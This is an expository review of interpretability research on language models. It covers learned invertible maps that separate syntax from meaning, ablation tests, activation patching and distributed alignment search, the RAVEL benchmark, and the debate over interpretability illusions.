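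Saha and colleagues concede that their result on meaning is "not entirely surprising", because paraphrases often share words. All their example paraphrases about libraries contain a form of "library", and none of the sentences about whales or dolphins do. An unordered list of words could probably score well on this test. That would be the natural baseline for meaning, and sentence length would be the one for syntax, but the paper reports neither.

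The test rules out memorisation of the training sentences, because its 627 sentences come from a different corpus. But Gemini wrote the same-template sentences for both training and testing, so the map may have learned some patterns in Gemini's writing as well as grammar.

In GPT-2 XL, the retrieval advantage was high at every layer. In DeepSeek-V3, the meaning centroids accounted for little of each vector in the first layers. These findings are compatible because a trained map can enlarge a component that makes up only a small part of the vector.

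### The ablations were in small recurrent networks

The abstract says that syntax and semantics in language models "dissociate under subspace ablation", but the paper reports only retrieval results for language models and lists behavioural tests as a next step. The researchers removed subspaces and measured the damage only in recurrent networks with 256 units, trained on artificial decision tasks.

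In one task, the network receives noisy evidence about motion and colour, plus a signal indicating which to report. There are two possible answers, so guessing scores 50%. The researchers trained an invertible map so that one block was sufficient for motion decisions and another for colour decisions. They then set one block to zero at every time step while the network ran. The table gives average accuracies over ten networks.

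| Block removed | Motion, % | Colour, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2 | 87.2 |
| Motion | 50.8 | 83.6 |
| Colour | 84.6 | 55.8 |
| Rest | 72.4 | 72.0 |

This is a double dissociation. The paper's index for it is the smaller of the two intended losses minus the larger of the two unintended ones, here 31.4 − 3.6 = 27.8 points, or 0.28. Permutations and rotations scored about zero on this task, so only the invertible map revealed the division.

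Results from the same networks show why retrieval can't replace ablation. A simpler method found a single direction that accounted for 77% of the variance in the motion evidence, but removing that direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The motion evidence was easy to read from that direction even though the network did not depend on the direction. The evidence for the language blocks comes only from retrieval.

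Ablation in a language model would take some adaptation, because the sentence vectors are averages over all tokens in the second-to-last layer and the model never computes with that average. But Q is linear, so one could apply it to each token's vector, delete the syntax block and map the result back. If the block matters for grammar, BLiMP accuracy should fall while the model's choice of content words stays sensible. Deleting the meaning block should do the reverse. Nobody seems to have published this test.

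Saha and colleagues used the blocks to predict human brain activity. The meaning block predicted activity in the language areas better than the syntax block did, and the undivided vectors predicted it better than either block. These results don't show whether the blocks separate syntax from meaning, because a block can predict better by holding more information of any kind.

### Does the map find the separation or make it?

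An invertible map can't add information, but it can change how much weight each direction gets, so the existence of a map with separate blocks for syntax and meaning is a weak result. If one linear probe reads syntax from the vectors and another reads meaning, their weights can be stacked as rows of a matrix, with more rows added to make it square. If the rows are linearly independent, the matrix is an invertible map with a syntax block and a meaning block.

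The right block's success therefore shows little more than two ordinary probes would. The wrong block's failure is more informative, because it means that meaning does not dominate the directions that best reveal syntax. Even so, Pythia 410M's vectors have 1,024 coordinates, so Q has more than a million entries, and the researchers fitted it on 3,900 sentences with two partners each.

The paper has several controls for this worry:

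- In the motion and colour networks, random maps with the same stretches as the learned ones had a dissociation index of 0.0009, and maps trained on shuffled answers 0.010, compared with 0.261 for the real ones.
- In networks trained on eleven tasks, pairs of tasks that share part of their computation never scored above 0.052.
- In an image model, maps trained on randomly permuted labels for content and artistic style had almost no retrieval advantage.
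- On pictures of handwritten digits, the same training separated a digit's content from its style (0.57 for style) but failed to separate its content from its category (−0.08), as it should, since the content determines the category.

The second and fourth controls are the best, because they show that the method can fail on real properties. The random-label control is easier to pass, because there is no reason to expect a map trained on meaningless labels to sort new images by their true style.

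None of the controls involves a language model. The most useful control to add would be a Pythia with random weights, since Hewitt and Manning's probe found many correct links even in a network with random weights. An untrained network's average vector still depends on which words are in the sentence and how many there are. If the untrained Pythia's vectors had a similar retrieval advantage, the separation would come more from the sentences and the map than from anything the model had learned.

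The third block, the rest block, is also unexplained. In the motion and colour networks, removing it lowered performance by about 15 points on both tasks. In the digit experiment, where the map had to separate content from category, it was the best of the three blocks for finding images of the same style. For language models, training does not require the rest block to be free of syntax or meaning. So even a perfect result would show only that the syntax block holds syntax, not that it holds all of the model's syntax.

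### Swapping a subspace between two inputs

The transfer tests of 2019 combined the syntax variable of one sentence with the meaning variable of another. Researchers can do something similar inside a model that has no such variables. They run the model on inputs A and B, replace one subspace of A's internal vector with B's, and let the model finish its computation. For a single direction v of length 1, the new vector is

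h_new = h_A + (v·h_B − v·h_A) v

This is an interchange intervention, also known as activation patching. It tests control, which retrieval doesn't.

Finding the right subspace is the difficult part. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced a method for learning it, distributed alignment search, in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. They first write a simple program that might describe the network. Then they freeze the network and train a rotation so that swapping a block of rotated coordinates changes the network's output as swapping a variable would change the program's. The score is the proportion of swaps that produce the predicted result.

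One of their networks receives four objects and has to output yes if the first two and the last two are both equal or both unequal, and no otherwise. For (A, B, C, C), the correct output is no. If a subspace encodes whether the first two are equal, then copying its value from a run on (E, E, F, G) should change the output to yes. In the first layer, the learned subspaces gave the predicted output in up to 100% of swaps, compared with 73% for the best groups of neurons and 50% for guessing.

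A subspace can pass every swap test and still not hold the variable it seems to hold. In a BERT model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, Geiger and colleagues found a subspace that seemed to encode whether one word implies another, as "taxi" implies "car", and every swap succeeded. But a second search split the subspace almost perfectly into two parts that encoded the identities of the two words. A "syntax subspace" that passed a swap test could likewise turn out to encode which function words a sentence contains, such as the "of course" that VGVAE copied.

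*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a version of the search that uses a general invertible map and adds a block for activity that has no effect on behaviour. In the language-model maps of Saha and colleagues, the rest block holds whatever the other blocks leave out, and that activity may well affect behaviour.

### Changing one property and leaving the others alone

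Swapping part of a model's representation to change one property may also change everything else. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that measures both the intended change and the side effects. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, objects and occupations, each with several attributes. Suppose a method proposes a subspace for "continent". Copying its value from Tokyo to Paris should make Llama 2 7B complete "Paris is in the continent of" with "Asia", but the model should still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". The score is the average of the two success rates.

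| Method | Score on new items, % | Score on new prompts, % |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the whole vector | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial linear probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Distributed alignment search | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| The same, also trained to spare other attributes | 60.1 | 65.6 |

The table lacks a baseline that leaves the vector unchanged. That baseline would score about 0 on changing the attribute and 100 on preserving the others, averaging about 50. Principal components and the sparse autoencoder, which both learn their coordinates without labels, score lower than that, and the best method scores 10 to 16 points higher.

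None of the five supervised methods could change a city's country without changing its language, or its latitude without its longitude, but language and continent could be separated. When methods with different training goals fail on the same pairs, the most likely explanation is that the model itself entangles those attributes. It would be useful to look for the same pattern with syntax and meaning, where pronouns and negation are obvious candidates. The benchmark's verb data is most relevant to this question because its attributes include definition and past tense.

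### A swap that works through an unused path

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that a successful swap can create an effect that the model never uses. Its example network copies a number x to its output. The network has three hidden units, with values (x, 0, x), and its output is 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃. Only h₃ contributes to the output, because h₁ varies with x but has weight 0, and h₂ has weight 2 but is always 0.

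Suppose we now swap along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which ignores h₃. With x = 1 and a second input of 5, the hidden vector changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is 2·2 + 1 = 5, which matches the second input, so the swap looks perfect. But the swap took the information about the second input from the disconnected unit and put it into the silent unit. The same problem arises in the earlier invented model, where coordinate B overrides A only at values that no real sentence produces.

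They found the same thing in GPT-2 Small. The test sentences mention two people, say Mary and John, and stop just before naming the person John gives something to. The model should prefer "Mary" as the next word. The researchers searched for a direction that encodes the order of the names, once in a feed-forward layer that earlier work had found unimportant for this task, and once in the residual stream, the running sum of all layers' outputs. In the table, a loss of more than 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

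| Swapped | Preference for the right name lost | Answer flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Swapping the whole feed-forward layer did nothing useful, but swapping one direction within it had a large effect, which is a warning sign. Removing the part of the direction that the next matrix maps to zero took away most of the effect in the feed-forward layer but little of it in the residual stream.

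Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" because the feed-forward direction flipped at most 4.2% of answers, in a model that gets 91.6% of them right. They consider this a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several parts of a model often contribute to one answer, so a part that removes half the preference matters even if it flips few answers on its own. Both points are fair. The low flip rate makes this a poor example of a misleading success, but the disappearance of the effect still shows what kind of direction it was.

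The reply's main argument is that good directions fail the check too. In the three-unit network, removing the disconnected part from h₃, the direction that really carries the signal, gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. But this calculation uses the shortened vector, while Makelov and colleagues swap along a direction of length 1. Rescaling the vector to length 1 brings the output back to 5, contrary to the prediction in a footnote of the reply that rescaling would make the result worse. The bad direction also gives 5, because removing the disconnected part turns both into the same direction, (0, 2, 1). The toy network therefore can't show whether the check works, and the GPT-2 results are better evidence.

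### Maps that can align anything

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, if the map may be nonlinear, any network can be aligned with any algorithm for the same task by some invertible map. Their main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different internal vectors, that every output is reachable from every layer, and that the network solves the task. Pimentel and colleagues also rely on the first assumption when they argue that BERT's vectors contain as much syntax as the text itself. If each input has its own internal vector, a flexible enough map can work out which inputs are involved and write in a vector that leads to the required answer.

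The experiments show that such maps can also be learned. On the task with the two names, nearly 100% of swaps made with a nonlinear map gave the predicted result in Pythia models with random weights, and also in untrained models too small ever to learn the task. Geiger and colleagues had found a weaker effect with rotations, where swap accuracy rose above chance in random networks with a very large hidden layer. They still concluded that their method can't build new behaviour from random structure.

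The hierarchy of permutations, rotations and invertible linear maps naturally stops there, because arbitrary maps could separate syntax from meaning in any network that keeps its inputs distinct. Restricting the search to linear maps is therefore an assumption about how models store information, and the results depend on it.

The other safeguard is to test a map on new material. When Sutter and colleagues tested the nonlinear map on names absent from its training data, its accuracy was low. The language maps still worked on sentences from another corpus, which counts in their favour. Linear maps also followed the model's real ability much more closely during training than nonlinear ones did. But their swap accuracy sometimes exceeded the model's own accuracy on the task, so even a linear map may learn part of the task itself.
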